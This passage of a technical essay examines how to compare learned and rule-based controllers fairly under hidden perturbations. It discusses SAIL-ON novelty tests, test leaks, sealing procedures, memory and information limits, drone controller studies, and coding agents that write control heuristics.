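DARPA, the US military's research agency, made one of the most thorough attempts to keep perturbations secret. Its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), criticised research in which the same people build a solution and invent the novelty that tests it. In the SAIL-ON programme, some teams wrote software to generate novelties, others built the agents, and a government team checked the results. The novelties had to be hard for both the agents and the researchers who built them to predict.

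In Monopoly, one of the test domains, an agent plays a series of games, and partway through something changes permanently, perhaps as subtly as a die becoming biased. According to *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), the evaluators did not publish the generator they used for scoring. The developers of the agent in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) knew only that the rules or the board might change. Their agent detected 73.8% of the novelties, and the evaluators kept the missed ones secret so that nobody could tune the detector to them.

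In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), an agent won 76.5% of ordinary Monopoly games against three baseline opponents. Under nine kinds of hidden novelty, its win rate ranged from 28.9% to 94.4%, so at least one novelty probably made winning easier.

DARPA did not require complete secrecy. Bidders had to state what information their systems would need, such as whether someone would have to tell the system that a change had occurred. *NovPhy* (2023), a testbed that follows the SAIL-ON setup in a clone of the game Angry Birds, defines both an informed and an uninformed setting, which could show how much such a message helps. But all seven learning agents played in the informed setting, while the three rule-based agents and the random agent played in the uninformed one. The table gives late pass rates after the change for some of these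 agents, averaged here over the eight kinds of novelty.

| Agent | Received a message about the change | Levels passed |
|---|---|---|
| DQN Adapt (network plus an adaptation component) | Yes | 44% |
| Naive Adapt (rule plus a search for new shots) | Yes | 18% |
| DQN Offline (frozen network) | Yes, but cannot use it | 15% |
| Eagle's Wing (rules) | No | 13% |
| Datalab (rules) | No | 10% |
| Random | No | 2% |
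| Pig Shooter (one rule: shoot at a pig) | No | 1% |

The frozen network is a fairer comparison with the rule-based agents than the top row is, because the message can't affect what the network does. It barely beats Eagle's Wing, while the top row shows a large win for learning. We don't know how much of DQN Adapt's 44% depends on the message, since it never played without one. The same is true of Naive Adapt, which is Pig Shooter plus a search that begins when the message arrives.

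The remedy is to run every contestant that can use a message both with and without it. For the reversal on the small plant, the difference in cost is 4. Testers should calculate the same difference for a network.

Detection scores also need a random baseline. In *NovPhy*, when some objects became magnetic, the agent that shoots at random "correctly" detected the change in 55% of trials, compared with 42% for Datalab and 46% for Eagle's Wing.

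### Leaks and how to find them

Even if no message announces the perturbation, the test software can accidentally reveal it. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* reports that SAIL-ON addresses this by expecting agents not to deliberately exploit syntactic or other cues. That works with honest developers, but a network in training will exploit any cue that raises its reward, possibly without anyone noticing, so it is safer to check the software for such cues.

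| Leak | How it gives the change away | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Telltale observations | Perturbed episodes have an extra data field or a slightly different first reading | Train a classifier to spot perturbed episodes from observations made before the change can have any effect; it should do no better than guessing |
| Resets | The simulator restarts at the change, or perturbed episodes run in a block and a controller keeps its memory between them | Look for restarts at the change; clear all memory between episodes, shuffle their order and see whether scores move |
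| Episode length | The change always comes at the same step, or perturbed episodes have another time limit | Compare the time limits, and calculate the chance that the change comes next, given that it hasn't come yet; it should be constant |
| Reward at test time | The reward drops at the change, and one contestant can read it | Feed that contestant a constant reward and rerun; its score should stay the same |
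| Repeated tuning | Builders revise their controllers after each result on the hidden set | Score the final versions on a second hidden set of equal difficulty and look for a drop |

A random onset is not enough to hide the timing. In *NovPhy*, each trial starts with between 1 and 40 normal levels. If every number is equally likely, the chance that the change comes right after level k, given that it hasn't come yet, is 1/(41 − k). That chance rises from 2.5% after the first level to 100% after the fortieth, so an agent can predict the change better as the trial goes on just by counting levels. Giving the change the same small probability at every step avoids this, as long as some runs contain no change. The protocol in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* (Pinto, Renz and colleagues) sensibly hides the number of tasks before and after the change. But it assumes that agents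 know there is only one change per trial, so an agent can stop looking once it has detected one.

Repeated tuning is the hardest leak to avoid, because it happens even when nobody sees the perturbations. Suppose a team submits twenty versions of a controller, each with a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluator tests each version on 100 separate episodes. The best of the twenty will score about 59% on average, by luck alone. If the rule-based controller gets only one submission, the learned controller gains an unfair advantage of about nine points.

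### Sealing the test

The following procedure closes most of these gaps.

1. Someone who builds none of the contestants writes the perturbation generator and records the families, severities and onset times. They publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone edited the file later.
2. All builders receive the same written description of what might change. For each contestant, they list every family that its training included or its design anticipated, which fixes its rung on the ladder.
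3. The builders hand over finished controllers. Network weights, rules and tuned constants all freeze at the same moment. A controller may still adapt during a run if that is part of its design.
4. The evaluator runs the leak checks on practice controllers that are not in the comparison.
5. The evaluator runs every contestant once through the whole set, in shuffled order and with unperturbed episodes mixed in.
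6. Builders receive only total scores while further rounds are still to come. After the last round, the evaluator publishes the generator and retires it.

Many comparisons come from a single group that cannot hire an independent evaluator. The group can still freeze all its controllers and then ask a colleague from another project to choose the perturbations. If even that is impractical, the group should report which rung the test reached. A rung 2 result with full disclosure is more useful than a supposed rung 4 result in which the same people wrote the network, the rule-based controller and the perturbations.

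## What a controller can achieve from observations alone

Hiding a perturbation makes the test valid, but it also makes the task harder. The controller loses some performance because it lacks information, and even the best controller could not avoid this loss. A tester who doesn't know how large the loss is will attribute it to flaws in the controllers.

### How hiding one number changes the problem

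In the nominal condition of the point on a line, the controller needs only the current position x to choose its push u, because the next position depends only on x and u. Such a problem is called a Markov decision process.

Now suppose θ is either +1 or −1 and is hidden from the controller. At x = 1, a push of −1 leads to 0 or 2, depending on θ. The full state is the pair (x, θ), but the controller observes only x, so the problem is now a partially observable Markov decision process. Earlier positions and pushes matter because they provide evidence about θ.

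### When no single policy is best everywhere

*The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) proposes that a benchmark should have at least one policy that is optimal in every training and test environment. Image classification usually meets this condition without deliberate design. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after its brightness changes, so one classifier can label both versions correctly. Similarly, changing the wall textures in a game doesn't change the best move.

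In many simulated robot tasks, the observation contains only the positions and velocities of the joints. Gravity affects how the velocities change, which a single reading can't show. A controller that uses only the current reading therefore has to respond to a given reading in the same way under weak and strong gravity, even though the best actions differ. Among such controllers, the one with the highest average reward across all the gravity levels is a compromise and may not be the best at any of them.

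Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) give a general version of this argument in *Contextualize Me*. They call a parameter such as gravity a "context". Contexts share states and actions but may differ in dynamics or rewards. They prove that if two contexts have no optimal policy in common, no policy that chooses actions from the current state alone is optimal in both.

Put like that, it is close to a tautology. The useful part is the step before it, which traces the trouble to a particular state. Take a policy that is optimal in context A and go through the states one at a time:

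- If a state can occur in both contexts and A's action is also optimal in B, keep the action.
- If a state can occur only in B, fill in B's best action. This costs nothing in A, where the state never occurs.
- If a state can occur in both contexts and A's action is not optimal in B, the state is a conflict.

If there are no conflict states, the patched policy is optimal in both contexts. So if the contexts have no optimal policy in common, there must be a conflict state, where no action is optimal in both. A blind policy must behave the same way there in both contexts, so it will be wrong in at least one, while a policy that receives the context can choose an optimal action for each.

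Benjamins and colleagues describe a task in which one action earns 10 in one context and 1 in another. Suppose the only other action earns 1 in the first context and 10 in the second, and the two contexts are equally likely. Any policy that cannot tell the contexts apart then averages 5.5, even if it picks actions at random. A network with the same limitation that only ties with the random baseline has therefore done as well as it could.

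A controller without memory can still adapt if the observations happen to encode the context, a possibility that Benjamins and colleagues acknowledge but don't consider reliable. This happens with the point on a line, where every episode starts at x = 1, so the position after one push reveals θ. The rule "push by −x if |x| is at most 1, and by +x otherwise" has no memory, yet its cost is 1 under θ = +1 and 5 under θ = −1, the same as for the sign-reversing rule, which remembers its last reading. But if the point starts at x = 3 in the nominal condition, the memoryless rule doubles x at every step, while the sign-reversing rule moves the point to 0 at once. Unless the starting position varies, a controller without memory can pass a test of memory.

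A comparison of controllers still needs some perturbations that break the principle, such as the reversed motor. The principle is more useful for judging whether a target is fair. When a perturbation breaks it, the score of a controller that knows the perturbation is not a fair target for one that doesn't.

### What the first push costs

On the small plant, one can work out the fair target exactly. Suppose that θ = +1 and θ = −1 are equally likely, and that the controller begins with a push of size e in either direction. The position moves to 1 + e or 1 − e. The expected value of x² at that step is

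½(1 + e)² + ½(1 − e)² = 1 + e².

The controller now divides the movement by its push to get θ, and moves the point to 0 with the next push. Adding the 1 for the starting position gives an expected total of 2 + e².

A small enough probe brings the cost arbitrarily close to 2. But a controller can't reach 2, because e = 0 gives it no information and wastes a step, which adds at least 1 to the cost. A controller given θ has a cost of 1. Every observation-only controller therefore has an average cost more than 1 above the oracle reference, and at least 1 of that gap comes from not knowing θ in advance.

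The sign-reversing rule, whose two costs average 3, is the case e = 1. Its first push is too large if reversal is this common. A probe of 0.1 would lower the average to 2.01. If a network averages 2.1, its cost is more than twice the oracle's, but only about 0.1 of the excess was avoidable.

The fair target also depends on how often the perturbation occurs. If reversal affects only one episode in ten, the best first push is −0.8, which scores 1.04 in normal episodes and 4.24 in reversed ones, an average of 1.36 (lower is better). A designer who knows the frequency can choose this push, while one who doesn't might start with a small test push and score about 2. Knowing the test's frequencies is therefore also an advantage, and either all designers or none should have it.

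When the position sensor is noisy, the controller needs a larger probe to identify the sign reliably, and this raises the expected cost. If the sensor error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the controller infers the wrong sign about 16% of the time after a probe of 0.1. A probe of 0.3 reduces that to about 0.1% but adds 0.09 to the expected cost.

Benjamins and colleagues define the optimality gap for plants too complicated to solve by hand. It is the average difference, across contexts, between the best possible return and the return of the policy under test. When the best possible return is unknown, they train a separate specialist for each context and use its return instead.

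One experiment used the cart-pole task with 64 pole lengths, from half to one and a half times the standard. A general network trained on all 64 lengths, without the length as an input, scored at least 30 points below the specialist networks and finished around 40% fewer episodes. This gap reflects both the missing information and the difficulty of training one network on 64 tasks at once. Only the part caused by missing information should be excused when judging the controller.

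Training a network that does receive the parameter can separate the two causes, but does not always. On a simulated walker in surroundings of varying viscosity, networks that received the viscosity learned faster and scored higher in the end. On a pendulum of varying length, however, receiving the length made no meaningful difference to average performance, and the network without it did far better at some lengths. A trained oracle can therefore be a poor upper reference point, like the noise-trained agents of Bono and colleagues, and an exact calculation is better where one is available.

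### What memory adds

Memory lets a controller infer the hidden parameter. On the small plant, the estimate from several steps is

θ̂ = Σ u(t)·[x(t+1) − x(t)] / Σ u(t)²,

which averages out noise and gives more weight to larger pushes. The formula needs past pushes as well as past positions. A move from 1 to 2 is normal after a push of +1 and indicates reversal after a push of −1, so a history of positions alone can be ambiguous.

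Controllers can store such evidence in several ways.

| Kind of memory | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frame stacking | The controller receives the last few observations together | Older evidence drops out of the window |
| Recurrent network | The network updates a set of internal numbers at every step, and training determines what they retain | It can fit quirks of the training environment |
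| Explicit estimation | A separate procedure computes θ̂ and passes it to the controller | It covers only the parameters that its author thought of |
| Sums and differences | The controller receives the running total of its error and the latest change in it | It cannot recall separate events, such as where a key was |

*The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* notes that agents for Atari games usually take four stacked frames as input. Other researchers trained a recurrent network on randomised physics and found that its internal state encoded the physical parameters, although nobody had programmed it to estimate them.

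A longer memory can help or hurt. Suppose the point has rested at 0 for a while when an outside shove moves it to 1. A controller with a short window no longer has evidence about θ and must probe again, at an average cost of 1 + e². A controller that kept its estimate moves the point straight back to 0. But if θ flipped while the point was at rest, that estimate is wrong, and the full-size correction sends the point to 2, at a cost of 4. The short-window controller's small probe still has a cost of only about 1.

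*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the game Battleship, in which a player fires at hidden ships on a grid, to separate the score an agent can reach with memory from the score it could reach with full information. The basic observation tells the agent only whether its last shot hit. A "perfect memory" version shows all past hits and misses, and a full-state version also shows the ships. Memory can bring an agent up to the perfect-memory score, but the full-state score is often out of reach because no record of past shots reveals where the remaining ships are. On the small plant, the perfect-memory and full-state scores correspond to 2 and 1, respectively.

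Tao and colleagues call a task memory-improvable if agents that observe more of the state score higher, with other factors roughly equal. If they don't, a network with memory that wins must be winning for some reason other than recovering hidden state. On standard simulated robot tasks, recurrent networks with part of the state hidden often beat memoryless networks that observed the full state. On a walker task where the networks received only velocities, wider networks scored higher, though each increase in width helped less. A recurrent network that is also larger than its memoryless rival may therefore win because of its size.

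### Sums and differences

Memory for control can be very simple. The proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, more than a century old and still standard in industry, keeps a measurement at a target. With the error written as y and the time between steps as dt, its command is

u(t) = K_P·y(t) + K_I·Σ y·dt + K_D·[y(t) − y(t−1)]/dt,

where the three K's are gains that an engineer tunes. The sum remembers persistent errors, such as those a steady wind causes, and the difference estimates how fast the error is changing.

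In *PID-Inspired Inductive Biases for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Control Tasks*, Char and Schneider (2023) tested whether such sums and differences could replace more elaborate memories in neural networks. Their simplest design, PIDE, feeds the three PID terms to a network. A more general one, GPIDE, learns which quantities to sum and can give recent steps more weight. They compared both with a tuned PID controller and two common memory designs, a transformer and a recurrent network called a GRU.

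One reason to put a network on top of the three terms is that it can respond to the sign of θ in the small plant. There, the latest change in position multiplied by the last push equals θu², which has the same sign as θ. A network that also receives its last push can compute that product and reverse its response. A PID controller only adds its terms, and no fixed gains bring the point to rest under both signs of θ.

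In one of Char and Schneider's tasks, the controller must move two masses, joined by springs, to target positions. In another, it must keep the plasma pressure in a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, at a target, first in a simple simulator and then in a more realistic model fitted to data from a real machine. Scores run from 0 for the worst average return in a test condition to 100 for the best, over five training seeds.

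| Task and change from training to test | PID | GRU | Transformer | PIDE | GPIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masses: fixed physics, same in test | 24 | 0 | 22 | 100 | 76 |
| Masses: fixed physics, then large variation | 64 | 0 | 60 | 79 | 64 |
| Masses: large variation in both | 79 | 52 | 84 | 87 | 100 |
| Tokamak: simulator, then realistic model | 89 | 41 | 40 | 0 | 55 |
| Tokamak: realistic model in both | 98 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 99 |

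On the two masses, networks with simple memories did best in every row, and the GRU did worse than two separate PID controllers throughout. But the GRU came first on a single mass with large variation in training and test.

The tokamak results go the other way. With training on the realistic model, all five controllers finished within two points of each other. After the switch from the simulator, PID won easily, and Char and Schneider acknowledge that no learned method matched its robustness. PIDE's zero is the most instructive result, because PIDE and PID receive essentially the same information about the error. Missing information can't explain why one got 0 and the other 89. (Nor is it purely a failure to generalise, since PIDE was also the worst of the five in the simulator it trained in.)

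Char and Schneider also tested four simulated robots with either their velocities or their positions hidden. Scores are scaled so that a policy without history gets 0 and one that sees both quantities gets 100. Averaged over the four robots, GPIDE scored about 85 with velocities hidden and 42 with positions hidden. This is probably because the difference between two positions gives the velocity almost directly, whereas adding up velocities gives only the change in position and accumulates errors.

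### Giving every contestant the same information

A controller can outperform others because it uses information better or because it has more of it. To tell which, testers should give every controller the same observations, history and information about the future. If that is impossible, they should report the difference and measure its effect, as they would for a message announcing the change.

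A controller's history includes its own past actions. In the tracking tasks, Char and Schneider let their networks remember only observations, to keep the comparison with PID fair. For someone choosing a controller to deploy, it is usually better to let both the network and the rule use past actions, since any real controller can record its own commands.

Rewards need the same care. In the robot tasks, the networks' memories also received past rewards. A walking robot's reward usually depends on its forward speed, so a controller that receives it may recover some of the velocity information that the tester meant to hide.

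Unequal access to future information is easy to overlook when comparing controllers. Suppose the point on a line, with θ = +1, starts at 0 and has to follow a target that moves up by 1 at each of ten steps. A controller that sees only the current target always arrives one step late, so its error is 1 per step and 10 in total. One that receives the next target in advance has no error. A network with this preview would therefore look far better than a rule without it, though the preview accounts for the whole difference. This imbalance arises easily when a drone follows a planned path. Even without the preview, a rule with memory can reduce its total error to 1 in this example by extrapolating from the last two targets.

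Some learned controllers receive the perturbed parameter as an input. In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) train policies in one context and aim for them to perform well in others, but the policies take the context as an input. This is reasonable when a sensor can measure the parameter. A fair baseline would then be a rule whose gains depend on the same parameter. Beating a rule that doesn't receive it would not show that the controller can adapt from observations alone.

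### Rules that cannot read images

Giving a network and a rule-based controller the same observations may not make the comparison fair. A network can learn from camera images or from a thousand past readings, but nobody can write a useful one-line rule on a million pixels, so the network would be certain to win.

The remedy is to give the rule an estimator, a component that turns images or long histories into a few quantities such as position and speed. The estimator may itself be a neural network, as long as someone tests its accuracy separately. Leeman, Zhan and colleagues take a related approach in *Seeing is Believing*. They learn a map from image features to a few measurements, with state-dependent bounds on its error, and design a feedback controller that allows for those errors.

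Suppose the estimator's error on the small plant is independent at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The rule u = −x then has a cost of 1 + 10 × 0.25 = 3.5 in the nominal condition, compared with 1 if it receives the exact position. Suppose also that a network that reads the images has a cost of 3 (an invented number). It beats the rule by 0.5, but estimation error adds 2.5 to the rule's cost, so the network may do better only because it extracts the position from the images more accurately. The tester can check this by training a second network on the estimator's output. If that network's cost is also about 3.5, the first network's advantage lies in perception. If the cost is still 3, the second network is probably doing something that the rule doesn't, such as averaging its readings over time.

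With this remedy, the rule is no longer strictly simple, and its estimator may fail when the images change, even if the control law is sound. Testers should therefore report the estimator's error separately for nominal and perturbed episodes. They should also train the estimator on images that cover the same conditions as the network's training images, or it will reintroduce the unequal exposure they had removed from the controllers.

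### A limit that applies to rules and networks alike

Control theory can sometimes show how well the best possible controller would perform before anyone builds one to test. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) explains such limits with the example of a person balancing a stick while watching one point on it. Watching a lower point makes balancing harder.

A simple model shows how the choice of observed point limits a controller. Suppose a stick of length L, with its weight at the tip, stands on a much heavier cart, and the controller observes only a point at height h on the stick. The stick falls at a rate p = √(g/L), where g is the strength of gravity. The cart and stick can also run away together at a rate z = √(g/(L − h)) while the observed point stays still, so the controller's reading doesn't change. A standard result shows that every linear controller with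 fixed gains that keeps the stick up must, at some frequency, amplify errors in the reading by a factor of at least (z + p)/(z − p).

| Height of the watched point | Minimum amplification |
|---|---|
| At the tip | 1 |
| Three quarters of the way up | 3 |
| Halfway up | 5.8 |
| About a fifth of the way up (19%) | 19 |

*How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021) examined whether these limits also matter for learned controllers. The experiments varied the height of the visible point on a simulated cart and pole. They also used either depth or colour images, which changed the perception noise but not the dynamics. One family of controllers was trained with reinforcement learning. The other used H∞ control, which minimises worst-case amplification, with a model fitted to data and a state estimated from the images. The theoretical limits had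 corresponding effects on the learned controllers' performance and data requirements.

This evidence comes from a single kind of plant, and it can help predict which settings will be hard but not exact scores. Testers can still use it to calculate how hard a new view will be before they perturb a camera. If the watched point drops from the tip of the stick to a fifth of the way up, both a network and a rule will probably do much worse. If the gap between them closes, the most likely reason is that the stick has become nearly impossible to balance from that view.

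## Building and tuning the rule-based opponent

A comparison is unfair if one controller has trained on the exact task for 200 million simulated steps while the other uses gains set by hand for a different task, even if both receive the same observations. RL researchers and control engineers each follow the habits of their own field, which tend to favour the network when the two kinds of controller are compared. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) measured this advantage in *Leveling the Playing Field*, using a simulated drone that has to follow a moving target.

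### Three advantages that only the network had

The rule-based contestant was a geometric controller, a standard control law for quadrotors (drones with four rotors). It first computes the acceleration the drone needs:

a = a_target − K_p·(p − p_target) − K_v·(v − v_target) + a term that cancels gravity,

where p is position, v is velocity and the K's are gains. It then tilts the drone so that the thrust points along a, using a similar formula to turn errors in tilt and rotation rate into a torque. Each formula has two gains for each of three axes, which makes 12 numbers, or 8 if the two horizontal axes share theirs. The learned contestant was a neural network, and its training adjusted 275,717 numbers.

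Kunapuli and colleagues identified three asymmetries in earlier comparisons and removed each one.

- **Objective.** A network trains on an explicit reward, while engineers often adjust gains by hand until the flight looks good enough. Kunapuli and colleagues tuned the 8 gains on the network's own reward by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores of the settings tried so far and uses it to pick the next one.
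- **Task data.** Engineers commonly tune a drone while it hovers, because mistakes in fast flight break hardware, and then keep those gains for every task. Here, both controllers practised on the same family of looping trajectories.
- **Knowledge of the coming trajectory.** The geometric law needs to know how the target will accelerate, but many implementations set those terms to zero, while networks often receive a list of upcoming points. Here, both controllers received the next ten points. The network read them directly, and the geometric controller estimated the target's acceleration from the differences between them.

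The same paper surveys four earlier studies that compared a learned drone controller with a classical one. In all four, only the learned controller was optimised for the task's objective. One study also trained its network on moving trajectories with a preview, while its classical controller had no such tuning and only a partial preview.

The next table shows how each advantage affected performance on an aerial manipulator, a quadrotor with a rigid arm whose tip has to follow the trajectory. The scores are average rewards over 1,000 trials, and the maximum is 15.

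| Setup | Classical | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| All three advantages equal | 13.792 | 13.621 |
| Gains set by hand | 13.494 | – |
| Tuned or trained only on hovering | 13.695 | 13.494 |
| No preview | 11.937 | 11.559 |
| Integral term instead of preview | 11.524 | – |

Hand-tuning lowers the classical controller's score by only 0.3 points, but that is enough to change the winner. Preview matters far more. The network wins by 1.7 points if only it has preview, while the classical controller wins by 0.4 if neither has it. Tuning on the wrong task lowers the score by just 0.1 points here, although it sounds like the worst of the three mistakes.

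The last row is odd because adding an integral term, the running sum in a PID controller, lowered the score. On hovering, the score fell from 13.756 to 9.955. An integral term does nothing if its gain is zero, so a controller with the term can match one without it. Unless the allowed range excluded zero, the tuner missed a better setting. Kunapuli and colleagues suspect that the integral term is sensitive to the gains the tuner picks. They don't report how many settings the tuner tried, so it is hard to know how close the other gains are to their best values.

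### What remained after levelling

On the plain quadrotor, the learned controller scored 14.196 and the classical one 13.447. On the aerial manipulator, they scored 13.621 and 13.792. The paper concludes that the classical controller outperforms the learned one on reward, but this is true only on the manipulator. On the quadrotor, the learned controller was clearly better, falling 0.80 short of the maximum compared with 1.55 for the classical controller. With 1,000 trials per controller, the random choice of trajectories is unlikely to explain either gap, but a second training run might change the learned controller's score by more than the 0.17 gap on the manipulator.

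The network corrects a large initial error faster than the classical controller but leaves a small permanent offset, while the classical controller's error shrinks to zero. The network is therefore better at tasks that need speed, which Kunapuli and colleagues demonstrated by having the manipulator catch a thrown ball. The table gives the share of balls caught for each amount of time available.

| Controller | 0.79 s | 1.09 s | 1.53 s | 1.99 s |
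|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that observes the arm's tip | 65% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Network that observes the centre of mass | 72% | 75% | 85% | 94% |
| Geometric controller | 30% | 37% | 49% | 97% |

The second network observes the same state as the geometric controller and still catches far more of the faster balls, so missing information doesn't explain the gap. Kunapuli and colleagues suspect the cause is the geometric controller's two-stage structure, which has to tilt the drone before it can move sideways. That is plausible, but all three controllers were optimised for hovering, and the paper doesn't include a geometric controller with gains tuned for catching.

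Two further tests changed the drone itself and gave opposing results. In the first, each test drone had a mass, inertia and thrust drawn at random from a 20% range. Kunapuli and colleagues tuned or trained each controller at three levels of variation (0%, 20% and 40%), so the rule-based controller was also tuned with domain randomization.

| Variation during tuning or training | Classical | Learned |
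|---|---|---|
| None | 12.005 | 13.345 |
| 20% | 12.162 | 13.558 |
| 40% | 11.834 | 13.506 |

The network wins every row by at least 1.3 points. The classical controller in this test had the preview but no integral or adaptive term. Without one, a drone 10% heavier than its controller assumes hovers 0.98/K_p metres below its target, where the position term supplies the missing thrust. With K_p = 10, it stays about 10 cm too low indefinitely. An integral term would remove this error. The network had no memory either, so it didn't win by inferring the mass from past flight. The result shows that this network beats this control law on drones of uncertain mass, but not that a network beats the law an engineer would choose for that problem.

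The second test changed the motors, which respond instantly in the simplified simulator but lag and have limits in the realistic one. When controllers built on the simplified dynamics were tested on the realistic ones, the learned controller scored 2.941 and the classical controller scored 12.709. Kunapuli and colleagues think the network had learned to switch between extreme commands, which real motors can't follow. After training on the realistic dynamics, the network scored 13.053 and beat the classical controller again, though only by about 0.3.

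Motor lag is on the top rung of the ladder described earlier, because it is a new family of perturbation for controllers built on the simplified dynamics. Variation in the drone's mass within the training range is on the bottom rung. So the network did better on variation it had been trained on, and the rule did far better on a change that was new to both. These results come from simulations of one type of vehicle, but they are the opposite of what a paper with an untuned rule and a familiar perturbation would have suggested.

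### How much one gain can matter

In the earlier test of the point on a line with sensor noise of standard deviation 3, the rule u = −x had a cost of 91, worse than random pushes. But nobody had tuned that rule. It is the k = 1 case of u = −kx, where the gain k can take any value.

| Gain k | Cost without noise | Expected cost with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 30.3 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 11 |
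| 0.08 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Tuning one number in the rule reduces its cost under noise from 91 to 7.5, which is below the cost of 11 for doing nothing. A hypothetical network with a cost of 10 would beat the untuned rule by a factor of about nine but lose to the tuned one.

Whether k = 0.08 is fair depends on what the builders could know when they chose it. If the training conditions contain no noise, a tuner can use only the middle column and will pick k = 1. If noise affects half the training episodes, the best gain is about 0.12, with an average cost of 6.1. Choosing 0.08 after seeing the noisy test would be cheating.

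Tuning also can't create a structure that the training conditions don't reward. With θ = +1, the plain rule and the sign-reversing rule both have a cost of exactly 1, so tuning on the nominal condition gives no basis for choosing the one that survives reversal. The training conditions have to include reversals, or the rule's author has to anticipate them.

Wei and colleagues found the same thing on a much harder system, a simulated humanoid. When they asked coding agents (language models that write, run and revise programs) for speed and return alone, three of nine sessions produced a passing controller, and all three fell in every test episode with motors 20% weaker. When they also asked for robustness, two of nine sessions passed, both with SIMBICON-type walking controllers. Their returns were 6027 and 5624, against 5579 for the RL reference, and they stayed up and moved forward in at least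 94% of episodes under each of five perturbations. With the weaker motors, the RL reference did so in 62.5% of episodes.

That is a strong result for rules, although the agents knew the perturbations in advance because they read the list before designing anything. The result still means that a rule built only for nominal return is a poor opponent in a robustness test, for the same reason that a network trained only for nominal return is.

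### When a machine writes the rule

Baselines are usually weak because researchers don't want to spend a month building them. Coding agents have made that a much weaker excuse. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, rules written by coding agents matched or beat deep RL on 10 of 13 problems, such as reducing drag or damping waves on a falling film of liquid. It remains to be asked whether that comparison is fair.

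The search budget looks good because each agent had the same number of simulator steps as the RL baseline on the same problem, and the steps used in bad runs that an agent stopped early still counted. The budget leaves out the agent's own computing, which cost about $12 per problem. It also leaves out whatever the language model had learned about fluid control from its training text, a source the RL networks didn't have.

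The paper is less clear about how it used test cases. The agents revised their controllers on runs with fixed seeds, and only the surviving controllers went on to held-out seeds, longer runs or altered problems, which is a sensible order. But the paper doesn't state which seeds produced the headline scores. If they were the fixed ones, the heuristics' scores are partly training scores. Choosing among several survivors by their held-out results would also leak test information into the selection, though less. In addition, the published rule for a convection task drives 15 heaters, while the paper's description of the benchmark lists 10. The study is good evidence that explicit rules can compete with deep RL on these problems, but weaker evidence for the exact count of 10 out of 13.

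The paper also compares heuristics written by four agents for the seven smaller problems under identical conditions. Their average normalised scores were 1.13 for Codex (running GPT-5.5), 0.98 for Claude Fable 5, 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.50 for Gemini 3 Pro. If 1 marks the best RL score, as the paper's normalisation suggests, RL beats or loses to the heuristic depending on which agent wrote it, which is a concern for anyone who relies on a single heuristic. Human authors presumably differ as much, and papers with a hand-written baseline almost never include a second author's attempt.

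The paper covers robustness in less detail. On one cylinder problem, the PPO network became unstable in a run five times the usual length, while the heuristic and a network trained with another algorithm, SAC, stayed stable. When the agents moved a cylinder controller unchanged to a faster flow, it scored −0.618, and further search in the new flow raised the score to 0.243. Only the first score would count under an unannounced perturbation, since the second reflects how easily one can repair the rule.

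The blog post *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) reports similar searches on video games and simulated robots. One agent wrote a rule for the game Breakout that works from the screen image alone and reached the maximum score of 864 after 14,504 steps of play. Weng warns against reading this as the number of steps needed to solve the game from scratch, since the agent had already discovered the strategy in an earlier version that read the console's memory. On 57 Atari games, the median score relative to a human baseline was 0.83 when Weng took the better of two input types for each game, and 1.18 when he took the best single run. Two standard PPO implementations had medians of 0.80 and 0.98. Whether the heuristics beat the stronger PPO baseline therefore depends on how many attempts the best score is chosen from.

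### What "simple" means after a search

The Breakout rule began as "predict where the ball will land and go there", which scored 387. The agent then raised the score to 507 by adding an offset to break repetitive rallies, to 839 by adding a correction for fast low balls, and to 864 by adding a condition that applies only once the score reaches 432. Each line is easy to read, but it is less clear whether the result is still a simple rule.

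Length is a poor measure. Weng argues that a 500-line program with clean parts can be easier to maintain than 80 lines in which everything affects everything else. For a comparison of controllers, four other quantities are more informative:

- The number of fitted constants. Zhang and colleagues' autoscaling rule has one, and the geometric controller has 8. One of the flow-control rules multiplies its whole observation by a "learned vector", which makes it a small linear network in all but name.
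- What the rule stores between steps.
- Whether the rule contains a simulator. Weng's agent wrote a walking rule for a simulated four-legged robot that earned about 2,290 with a rhythmic gait alone and over 6,000 once it also planned ahead in a copy of the simulator. After an unannounced change, that copy is wrong. If somebody corrects it, the rule knows the perturbation and belongs with the oracle reference.
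- How many candidates the search went through before it reached this rule.

A search can fit a rule's constants to its test episodes in ways that are hard to notice. The falling-film rule has a gain of 0.3475133 and a delay of 11 steps. The delay has a physical meaning, since a wave needs time to travel from the sensor to the jet that damps it, but the gain doesn't need seven decimal places. When the agent adapted the rule from five jets to ten, the gain became 0.28 and the delay 8, while the structure stayed the same. This is some evidence that the structure matters more than the exact digits, which are mostly left over from the search.

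Machine search also makes a failure to find a good rule more meaningful. Beating a rule that an engineer wrote in a spare afternoon is weak support for the ambitious claim. The support is much stronger if a capable agent spends the network's full training budget on explicit rules and still falls short, although this shows only what that agent failed to find.

### A fair heuristic

A rule-based heuristic is a fair opponent if its builder had the same objective, training conditions and observations as the learned controller, if its tuning stopped either at the same budget or when further tuning no longer helped, and if nobody used the test to choose it.

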